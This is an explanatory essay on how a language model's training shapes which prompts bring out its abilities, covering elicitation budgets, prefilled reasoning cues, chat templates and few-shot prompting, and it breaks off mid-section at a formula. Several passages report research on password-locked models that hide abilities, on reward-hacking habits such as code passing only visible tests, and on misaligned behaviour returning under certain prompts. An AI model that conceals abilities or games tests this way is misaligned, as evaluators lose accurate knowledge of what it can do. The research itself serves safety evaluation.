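# How the right way to prompt a language model depends on how it was trained

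## What does it mean to elicit a model's abilities?

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. The same model can do a task well under one prompt and badly under another, and a prompt that suits one model often does little for another. Elicitation is everything people do to bring out a model's abilities, including the wording of the prompt, any solved examples in it, the settings that control randomness and length, the tools and software around the model, and in some cases further training. Anyone who tests a model chooses an elicitation method, knowingly or not, so the score depends on both the method and the model.

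A Python function is supposed to return the median of a list of numbers. When the list has an even number of entries, it returns one of the two middle numbers instead of their average. A tester could present this problem to a model in four ways.

| Style | What the prompt contains | Kind of model it suits |
|---|---|---|
| A document to continue | A page laid out like a programming forum: a title, the faulty function, a user's complaint, then the heading "Accepted answer" with nothing after it | Base model |
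| A request to an expert persona | "You are a senior Python developer. Please review this function and explain what is wrong with it." | Chat model |
| An exam question | "State the error in this function (1 mark) and write a corrected version (2 marks)", with a follow-up that challenges the answer | Chat model or reasoning model |
| An agent's task | A folder of code, a command line, and the instruction to make the failing test pass without editing the tests, then stop | Agent trained by reinforcement learning |

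A base model has only learned to predict text. A chat model has been trained further to answer as an assistant, a reasoning model has learned to write out its reasoning before it answers, and an agent works through many steps with tools. The matches in the table are loose, and a good chat model will handle all four prompts, but a base model may follow the persona request with a second request to the same developer, since a page that contains one such request could easily contain several.

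### What each stage of training adds

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They collect a very large body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model so that each token becomes more probable given the tokens before it. In symbols, this training lowers the average of −log p(token | earlier tokens). GLM-5, a model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, was trained on about 27 trillion tokens, according to *GLM-5* (2026). The objective is the same for questions as for any other text, so a base model, which has had only this training, treats a prompt as the opening of a document and outputs a likely continuation.

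Everything after that stage is called post-training. It usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the prediction objective but changes the text to requests paired with good answers. *ZGCM-1* (2026) puts all its examples into one common format for messages and tool calls, and counts prediction errors only on the assistant's words. A model trained this way learns to write the assistant's side of a conversation, so its prompt is a turn in a dialogue and the likely continuation is a reply. The examples can also include tool use. Each of the 30,395 demonstrations in *Davinci-Tool* (2026) contains a user's task, the available tools, the assistant's actions, what the tools returned and the final response.

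A demonstration shows a model one acceptable answer, but not which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds this comparison. In the usual method, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an instruction-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt and people rank them. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to where it started. On instruction-following tasks, people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, to those of much larger base models. After RLHF, a prompt works as a request from someone who will judge the reply, and training shapes the reply's tone and length as much as its content.

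Outcome-based reinforcement learning replaces the human judge with a check on the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1, the best-known early case, learned to reason at length from rules that rewarded a correct answer in the correct format, with no human preference data. In GLM-5's reasoning stage, the model makes 32 attempts at a problem in mathematics, science or code, and a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Each attempt's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 8 of the 32 attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a passing attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and a failing one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in passing attempts more probable and those in failing attempts less probable. If all 32 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns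 nothing from the problem. The prompt at this stage is a problem with a checkable answer, and training doesn't prescribe how the model reaches the answer.

The same method produces agents when the model is given tools. GLM-5's training used more than 10,000 checkable scenarios built from software repairs and command-line jobs, along with search questions that take many steps. The model issues a command and the environment returns output, over and over, until the attempt ends and a program checks the outcome. Only the tokens the model wrote count in the training update. A prompt in this kind of training is a job with a goal, some tools, and an end result that will be checked.

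Real pipelines are messier than this sequence. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) mixed instruction data and written-out reasoning into the later part of base training, so a recent base model has already been trained on plenty of dialogue. They then made three models from one base: one that reasons at length, one that answers briefly without a reasoning trace, and one that went straight to reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and merging them into a single model. GLM-5's training returned to reward models after the agent stage, and to human-written answers as a guide to style. One product can therefore be a chat model, a reasoning model and an agent at once.

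Other text and software also come between a person's words and the model. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation to set the model's role and rules. A chat template is the fixed set of markers that separates system, user and assistant text in the format the model was trained on. Using the wrong template can hurt performance. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which fixing the template helped more than the reinforcement learning under study, which is one of many signs that training data determines which cues work. Prefilling means writing the first words of the reply and letting the model continue. A scaffold, or harness, is the program that gives an agent its tools, instructions and memory and runs the loop of action and response.

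### Capability within a budget

We can write A(m, T, e) for the average score of model m on a set of tasks T under elicitation e. A benchmark result is one value of A, and a different e would have given a different value. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report model abilities, says a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

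Now let B be a budget, in money, tokens, staff time or access to the model's internals, and let E(B) be the set of elicitations that fit within it. Capability within the budget is the best score available:

C(m, T, B) = the maximum of A(m, T, e) over all e in E(B)

The elicitation gap of a test that used some particular elicitation e₀ is the shortfall:

G = C(m, T, B) − A(m, T, e₀)

Suppose an evaluator has 50 faulty functions like the median one and can try five elicitations on the same model. The figures are invented.

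| Elicitation | Cost | Functions repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | $5 | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Expert persona | $5 | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| Three solved examples, then the question | $10 | 19 of 50 (38%) |
| Command line, test runner and up to 20 steps | $150 | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| The same, after fine-tuning on other repairs | $3,000 | 36 of 50 (72%) |

If each elicitation may cost at most $200, capability is 62% and the plain question has a gap of 22 percentage points. If the limit is $5,000, capability is 72% and the gap is 32 points, although the model and the original test are the same. A gap therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the budget. The persona's lead of one function could easily be due to chance, since with 50 tasks each score has a standard error of about 7 points. The same noise inflates a maximum, because the best of several scores is probably a slightly lucky one.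 The usual remedy is to pick the elicitation on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

Evaluators do take such maxima in practice, over small sets. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) ran every model in both a standard harness and the model's original one, and reported the higher score. The number of tokens a model may use on an answer can also determine which model scores best. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), the smallest model, LLaMA-3 8B, led on a set of 198 hard science questions when limited to 256 to 512 tokens. At 1,024 tokens LLaMA-3.3 70B overtook it, and by 4,096 GPT-OSS 20B had matched the 70B model.

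For dangerous abilities, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases the budget on the effort that a motivated bad actor would make, but concedes that there is "no clear boundary", since some further improvement is always possible. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that such actors differ in skill, expertise and computing power, which means that each has a different E(B). AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also justifies the effort by noting that research has found gains from elicitation comparable to those from training with five to twenty times the computation.

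The definition has to restrict which prompts are allowed, because otherwise a prompt could contain the answers and every model would score 100%. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having a capability if it performs well under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For example, if the task is to translate French words into English, a prompt that asks for the work of a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not. The paper's definition excludes gains from fine-tuning, while capability within a budget includes them only if the user in question could fine-tune the model.

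### What a success proves and what a failure proves

In the summer of 2020, OpenAI began letting outsiders use GPT-3, the largest base model at the time, and many of them published lists of things it could not do. On 17 July, the essayist Gwern replied, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means running the model and reading its output. Gwern explained why in a longer essay: "The question is not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works." Arram Sabeti's blog post *GPT-3* (2020) separately made the same point, that a failure proves only that the particular prompt did not work.

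Put in terms of the maximum, one high score sets a floor under C. One low score leaves C wherever it was.

Gwern based this mostly on experience, having found that a different prompt or setting eventually worked nearly every time GPT-3 failed. The essay also describes one case that is closer to a test. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had used AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a modified version of GPT-3, to gather questions that GPT-3 supposedly failed. Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, and it solved half of them. That result probably overstates the effect a little, because Marcus and Davis had selected the questions for failure, and some would be solved on a second try by chance.

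Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew the models had abilities they didn't show without it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations, without the password, was often enough to bring out the hidden ability. For tasks with long written answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of it.

Even when a model does not fail on purpose, the cause may be something other than a lack of ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and faulty parsing of the answer as possible causes, and calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

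The asymmetry is real, but people overstate it in both directions. A success can be luck. A model that guesses among four options will be right at least once in ten tries 94% of the time, so one correct answer in several attempts is a poor standard for multiple-choice questions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore counts a task as within a model's reach only if the probability of success exceeds a set threshold. A success can also come from information in the prompt. If the forum page in the median example were titled "Wrong result for lists of even length", the title would give the model most of the diagnosis.

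Each failure to elicit an ability makes it less likely that the model has it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that if it does, each new kind of elicitation has a 30% chance of revealing it. After five failures, the probability that the model has the ability drops to 14%, and after ten, to about 3%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so they need to be varied. Ten rewordings of one prompt are far from independent. Gwern accepted this too, and wanted four causes ruled out before anyone blamed the model: too little context, a poor prompt, tokenization that hides individual letters and digits, and random sampling. On one task, judging whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, Gwern checked the probabilities behind the model's answers. They stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples the prompt contained. This is stronger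 evidence that the model lacks the ability than a run of wrong answers, because a prompt that partly worked should have shifted the probabilities at least slightly.

Researchers disagree about how much such evidence can show. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a developer could argue that a model is unable to do serious harm in cyberattacks. It asks for a documented search for the ability, independent review of the transcripts and, ideally, fine-tuning that also failed to bring the ability out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues, in effect, that no amount of this evidence can establish an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether an elicitation is the best one. It cites a new scaffold that took GPT-4 Turbo from 5% to 71% on one kind of software exploit. At least one developer's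 policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), likewise treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Barnett and Thiergart are right that such evidence cannot limit what a model might do with methods not yet invented. But a wide and well-documented run of failures can support the narrower claim that a model cannot do something with present methods and a stated budget.

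## Why does training decide which prompts work?

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights. Apart from supplying information, it can only change which continuations are likely, and training has already set which kinds of continuation are likely after which kinds of text. If "Answer:" is mostly followed by one-line answers in the training data, a prompt that ends in "Answer:" will mostly produce one-line answers, even from a model that could have written out a full solution.

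Let x be the prompt, c the opening of the reply (its first few tokens) and y the rest. Then

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) p(y | x, c)

The factor p(c | x) is the probability that the model opens with c, and p(y | x, c) is the probability that it then continues with y. A model may fail a problem because no opening leads to a good solution, or because it rarely produces the openings that do. Prefilling separates these two causes, which an ordinary test mixes, because the tester writes c and the model generates only y.

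Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) applied this to Olmo-3-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They first had it answer MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, four times. The last sentence of their prompt had no full stop, so most replies began by adding one. The text right after that full stop made a large difference.

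| Opening of the reply | Share of replies | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop, then a blank line | 29% | 71.6% |
| Full stop, then a single line break | 56% | 24.8% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |

Multiplying each share by its accuracy and adding the results gives the model's overall score, 41.5%. After a blank line, 95% of replies continued with "Okay". After a single line break, the most common next word was "Answer", and only 14% of those replies were correct. Problem difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap, because on the 340 problems where the model used both openings, replies with a blank line were still correct 47 percentage points more often than the rest. To test whether the opening caused the difference, the researchers had to set it themselves.

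### Two fixed tokens

They wanted to find good openings without using the correct answers. They listed the model's 20 most probable openings of up to two tokens, averaged over 100 training problems. From each opening they sampled 16 replies to each of 30 problems and measured how far the final answers agreed, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of replies that gave answer a. Sixteen identical answers have an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split between two answers has 1 bit. The search picks the opening with the lowest average, on the assumption that correct answers coincide more often than wrong ones do. For Olmo-3-7B it picked a full stop and blank line (one token) followed by "Okay", which cut the average entropy from 1.46 bits to 0.44. When the researchers later scored 500 openings against the answer key, this one came eighth, about one point below the best.

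They then used this same opening for every problem and compared the base model with a version trained directly from it by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, a larger base model from Alibaba, the search picked "Alright" followed by a comma. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, AMC 23 and AIME 2024 contain harder competition problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. Each score is the percentage of single replies that were correct.

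| Model and test | Base model | Base model, opening fixed | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B, AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |

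On MATH-500, a two-token opening improved Olmo's score as much as reinforcement learning did. On the two harder competitions, the model trained with reinforcement learning still scored clearly higher, so the opening doesn't account for all of its gains.

Longer replies explain only part of the effect. The cue raised Olmo's average reply from 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but some other openings produced replies twice as long as the cue's and scored below the plain base model. When every reply was cut off at the same length, the cue was ahead from 1,000 tokens onwards. The wording of the opening also matters, since ten random fixed openings scored between 27% and 47%. A prompt optimiser with access to the correct answers selected "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which scored 67%. This was lower than the score for "Okay", which contains no instruction.

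To find out what reinforcement learning had changed, the researchers gave the base and trained models identical text and compared their predictions for each next token. The predictions differed most at the first two tokens of the reply and only slightly after that. The probability of the cue had risen from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. Training had mostly changed how likely the models were to produce the cue, p(c | x), and had barely changed what they wrote after it, p(y | x, c).

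Swapping the two models' openings confirmed this for Olmo. The base model got 78% right when it continued openings written by the trained model, slightly more than the trained model got alone. The trained model got only 44% right when it continued the base model's openings.

Reinforcement learning had also taught the model to produce good openings mainly under one prompt. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 90% with the prompt used in its training, but 54% with another ordinary prompt that asked it to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. Fixing the opening raised the second score to 92%. Testing the model with only the unfamiliar prompt would have underestimated it by more than 35 points.

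### Turning "chicken" into a cue for reasoning

Olmo 3's developers published its training data, so Wang and colleagues could look for the source of the effect. In mid-training, the later part of base training, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces (long worked solutions written by other models) begin with "Okay". To test whether this was the cause, the researchers took the model from before mid-training and trained it three times on 10 billion tokens, in the same order and with the same random seed. The first run used the original text. The second replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. The third made the same replacement and also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in short question-and-answer documents.

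| Word after the full stop and blank line | Original text | "Okay" renamed | Renamed, and "Okay" redirected to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed opening | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| "Hmm" | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

On one algebra problem, the model trained on the original text followed "Chicken" with an invented puzzle about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the renamed text wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. In ordinary sentences, it still used "chicken" to mean a bird or a food. Scores in the table are low because the runs were short. With the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training, renaming raised the score with the "Chicken" opening from 18% to 77%.

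Removing "okay" from mid-training did not erase its effect. With the word prefilled, the model still reasoned and scored 38%. Earlier training had probably already formed the association, since the cue helped even before mid-training began. Only a competing use, as the start of a question, destroyed it. But removing the word cut the probability that the model would produce it after the blank line from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million. An evaluator who samples from such a model in the usual way would almost never see "Okay" as an opening, although it still works when prefilled.

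Frequency alone doesn't explain which words work. "Hmm" opens only 13 of about 148,600 traces, yet it did nearly as well as "Okay" on the original text. The model has probably generalised across words that people use in similar ways. The surrounding text also matters. The researchers repeated the experiments on SmolLM3-3B, a smaller open model whose training data had a larger share of reasoning traces. After the redirection, "Okay" scored 2.4% when it followed a blank line and 25% when it followed the marker that opens a reasoning section.

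An instruction in the prompt can get its effect in the same way. The researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, in Olmo's mid-training text and retrained the model. With nothing prefilled, its MATH-500 score with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6.4% to 16.5%. The score with "Think step by step" also rose, from 12.2% to 14.9%, even though that phrase was gone from the text. Part of the 10-point gain may therefore be a general effect of the edit. Still, after retraining, the nonsense instruction worked at least as well as the real one.

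All of this evidence comes from open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, tested almost entirely on mathematics. Both retrained models learned from synthetic traces that repeat the same few openings, which may make their cues unusually strong. The search found no useful cue for Llama-3.1-8B. The opening that produced the most agreement among that model's replies was the end-of-text marker, presumably because replies without an answer all count as agreeing.

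Models with full post-training gained little. Olmo's chat version rose from 92.1% to 93.7%, and its reasoning version did not improve. Qwen3-14B in its reasoning mode lost 7 points with a prefilled opening that had helped its base model. The experiments don't show what longer, multi-stage training adds, or whether a short opening matters much to an agent that works through hundreds of steps.

### Chat templates on base models

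The cue search also found little to improve in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra training on mathematical text. The model already scored 63% on MATH-500, and its best opening added about 3 points. Earlier work by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, suggests why. They gave this model and a smaller one the same problems in four formats. One was the R1 template, which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero and which describes a conversation where an assistant reasons between tags before answering.

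| Format of the prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 61.8% | 69.0% |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| Qwen's chat template | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| R1 template | 21.2% | 0.0% |

The Qwen models did best with no context around the question, although base models are supposed to need some before they will answer. Liu and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers used question-and-answer pairs from chat models during base training. If the developers joined each question directly to its answer, with no markers between them, a bare question matches the format of the training text. This remains a hypothesis, because Liu and colleagues inferred it from the scores and did not test it by retraining Qwen on different data, the way Wang and colleagues retrained Olmo. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise attributes the Qwen2.5 models'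 ability to follow instructions to synthetic data in their base training, and warns that these models may not represent base models in general. By contrast, Llama and DeepSeek base models answered questions more often with the R1 template than without it.

The choice of template can also make reinforcement learning look more or less effective than it is. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with three of the formats, leaving out the worked examples. Given suitable training questions, each version reached an average of about 40% over five mathematics tests. Before training, the model scored 7.9% with the R1 template and 33.1% with the question alone, so training appears to have added 32 points in the first case and 7 in the second. Most of the 32-point gain came from overcoming the effect of an unsuitable prompt.

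### Instructions that were present during training

In October 2025 two groups independently published inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers add an instruction to the training data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to arithmetic problems, written in capital letters. Normally the model picks up both habits. But when every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English if that prompt was missing, though still often in capitals.

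The researchers explain this by the training objective, since fine-tuning lowers −log p(reply | prompt). If the prompt already makes Spanish likely, the choice of language adds little to this loss, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. The prompt doesn't make capital letters likely, so the model still learns to use them. This explanation requires that the instruction already mean something to the model, which the researchers tested with a line that originally meant nothing. They first trained a small model to answer in Spanish whenever the system prompt was "You are Bob". After that, "You are Bob" worked about as well for inoculation as the plain instruction to speak Spanish. A matching test, which linked "You are Alice" to capital letters, gave a much weaker effect.

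Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, compared many instructions for suppressing bad habits, such as writing code that passes only the visible test. In four settings, the more strongly an instruction brought out a habit before training, the better it suppressed the habit afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was the base model Qwen2-7B, where none of the instructions brought out the habit beforehand but all still reduced it, so bringing out the habit before training can't be the whole mechanism. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

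Inoculation makes a behaviour depend on the prompt but does not remove it. Tan and colleagues also tested it on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault such as insecure code starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Inoculation nearly eliminated these answers under the default prompt, but a short system prompt about the security of the model's code could bring them back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that certain prompts could also bring back misaligned behaviour after two other remedies, mixing in harmless data and fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards, and that these prompts can be hard to predict. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) notes that a close paraphrase of the original instruction can be enough to bring the behaviour back.

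The trigger does not have to be a meaningful phrase either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented "quarantine" token in the training prompts. Prompts that negated the token often still brought out the bad behaviour, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. As with "chicken", the model had learned what tends to follow the token more than what a sentence containing it means.

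Both 2025 papers studied only supervised fine-tuning and dealt mainly with habits, while the cue experiments dealt with abilities. The papers still show that a behaviour's absence under the default prompt is weak evidence that it is gone, especially if the developers trained the model with an instruction that the evaluator has never seen.

### Does reinforcement learning teach or elicit?

If two tokens can recover most of what reinforcement learning achieved, perhaps the training taught the model nothing new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already argued this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They found that the base models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' replies, and that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. Six popular reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.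 Distillation, in which a model trains on the output of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning.

Much of the dispute turns on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k replies is correct. If each reply succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time. Its average score on single replies is 26%, but with 256 replies it will almost certainly solve both. Now suppose training raises A to 95% and lowers B to zero. The average on single replies rises to 47.5%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. These figures are invented, but *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns of this pattern and recommends that researchers report which problems the base model solved and the trained model lost. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is another name for outcome-based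 reinforcement learning.)

Later papers support both sides. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's final outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. By contrast, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that training made a model able to solve some problems that the base model had not solved in 256 attempts, although it increasingly lost the ability to solve others as training continued. The gains came from updates on problems that the model had failed in all eight sampled attempts. Updates on problems with higher success rates could lower pass@256.

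That result suggests that the choice of training problems matters a lot. In training like GLM-5's, the model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt, so ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make it better at problems it already solves some of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a planned sequence of training problems, called a curriculum, can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

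The cue experiments fit the view of Yue and colleagues on easier problems but are inconclusive on harder ones. Without any cue, the Olmo base model solved 94% of MATH-500 within 16 attempts, so training could add little except reliability. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 52% within 16 attempts and the trained model solved 69%. The gap could mean that training extended the model's abilities, but the test has only 30 problems and each figure has a standard error of about 8 points.

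Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. A language model gives almost any text some probability, however small, so with enough attempts it would nearly always produce a correct solution. If a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts and a trained model solves it half the time, training has added an ability for anyone making a realistic number of attempts. In the small models that these papers studied, reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities reliable, sometimes added a few and sometimes removed a few. The trained model is usually more capable when each model gets one attempt, but the base model can be more capable when each gets hundreds.

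## How were base models prompted, and why did it work?

GPT-3 was a base model, so people who wanted an answer from it in 2020 had to write the start of a document that the answer would naturally continue. This became known as prompt programming. Developers still test base models this way, and researchers use the same method to find out how much post-training adds.

### Solved examples

The simplest method was to put solved examples before the question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, compared prompts with no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot) and several (few-shot). In the table, TriviaQA and WebQuestions are sets of factual questions. BLEU measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

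| Test | No example | One | Several |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, % correct | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions, % correct | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| French to English, BLEU | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |

GPT-3's WebQuestions score nearly tripled when the prompt included a few examples, although questions on other subjects are very unlikely to have supplied the missing facts. The paper suggests that the style of the WebQuestions questions or answers was unfamiliar to GPT-3, and that the examples helped it adapt.

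Another test, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage shows that it must end after one more word, so a model that predicts text also gives probability to longer endings. GPT-3 reached 86.4% accuracy when the prompt put several solved fill-in-the-blank examples before a passage in the same format. With only one solved example, models of every size did worse than with none, perhaps because they needed several to recognise the pattern.

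### Do examples teach a task or identify it?

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that GPT-3 often doesn't learn a task from the examples in its prompt, though the title of the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, implies that it does. Nobody could learn French vocabulary and grammar from ten sentence pairs, so in translation the examples must mostly indicate which of the model's existing abilities to use. They called this task location. If they were right, a clear prompt with no examples should work about as well.

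They tried two such prompts. The "simple colon" prompt has the label "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" on the next line, with nothing after it. The "master translator" prompt gives the French phrase, followed by "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". They ran both on Babbage and Curie, two smaller versions of GPT-3, and reran the format from OpenAI's paper for comparison. They scored the translations using BLEU.

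| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, a prompt that used only two labels and a colon scored more than 5 points higher than one with ten examples in OpenAI's format. Adding ten examples to the labels barely improved the score, and adding a single example lowered it. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and concluded that the model was treating the single example as an earlier part of the same story.

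The experiment covers one language pair, and it doesn't show that examples are useless. OpenAI had reported 38.3 for the 13-billion-parameter model with 64 examples, higher than any score in the table. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't repeat that test because their access was limited. They also noticed that in many zero-shot failures the model had written another French sentence, or a row of underscores for a student to fill in, rather than a bad translation. They predicted that removing these cases would bring the zero-shot and 64-shot scores close together, but did not check.

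Later work suggests that examples do more than identify the task. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier finding that random labels in the examples barely hurt classification, which fits task location. They then tried something similar with open-ended requests, using MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. The base model Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 with no examples and 7.81 with six good ones. When they paired each example question with the answer to a different question, the score fell to 2.13, presumably because the model continued the pattern of answering the wrong question. When they removed the questions and kept only the answers, it scored 6.98, so much of the benefit came from showing what a good answer looks like.

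### Writing the first part of a document

A person who writes a request has one reader in mind. A base model's output, as Reynolds and McDonell point out, is spread over all the ways that anyone might have continued the text. A good prompt therefore has to make the wanted continuation likely and the unwanted ones unlikely. Suppose someone gives a base model the faulty median function with a bare question:

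```
Why does this function return the wrong median?

def median(numbers):
    s = sorted(numbers)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

Nothing here marks the end of the question, and people who post such questions usually go on to describe the problem. A likely continuation (invented, like the rest of this example) is "I'm passing in [1, 2, 3, 4] and expecting 2.5, but I get 3. Any ideas? Thanks in advance." This is a good prediction, but it doesn't help the user. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists similar behavior in base models, which repeat the question, invent more questions, or add background instead of answering.

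The same problem can be written as a page from a book:

```
DEBUGGING NUMERICAL PYTHON
Second edition
By two maintainers of a statistics library

Exercise 4.3
The function below should return the median of any non-empty
list of numbers. Find the error and correct it.

def median(numbers):
    s = sorted(numbers)
    return s[len(s) // 2]

Solution to Exercise 4.3
The function gives the wrong result when
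```

The title and edition make edited technical prose more likely than a forum post, and the line about the authors makes competent prose more likely. The heading "Solution" marks the end of the question. Because the last sentence is unfinished, the next words almost have to name the condition that causes the error, such as "the list has an even number of entries". After the solution, the model would probably write Exercise 4.4, so the user sets that heading as a stop string, which is text that makes the software end the output when it appears. The page doesn't contain the diagnosis, so a correct answer is still evidence of the model's own ability.

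Gwern's advice from 2020 follows the same reasoning. Gwern suggested imagining that a person had already written the text you want, and asking how its first sentences would read. To get a simple summary, for example, you could put the line "My second grader asked me what this passage means" before the passage. If GPT-3 still produced the wrong kind of text, Gwern wrote the start of the answer too. Literary parodies kept turning into book reviews until the prompt included the first two or three sentences of a parody. Prompts worked best without irrelevant details, since details in human writing usually matter later. Gwern set the temperature, which controls randomness, low for questions with one right answer and high for fiction. Gwern also picked the best of several outputs, keeping about one GPT-3 poem in every three to five, so the published samples show what a patient user could get rather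 than the model's average output.

The same cues work on a recent small model. QSTN's *Guide*, written for a toolkit that runs surveys on language models, asked Qwen3-0.6B-Base how it would most enjoy spending a quiet afternoon and offered four lettered options. When the prompt ended after the options, the model described percentages of people choosing each one. When the prompt ended in "Answer: (", it produced "A". This answer is in the right format but may not reflect a preference, since "A" may just be a common letter after an opening bracket.

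### Errors in the context

Gwern also warned against typos and mistakes in a prompt, because a model might infer a careless author and predict more careless text. We can express the idea as a mixture:

p(y | x) = Σ p(a | x) p(y | x, a)

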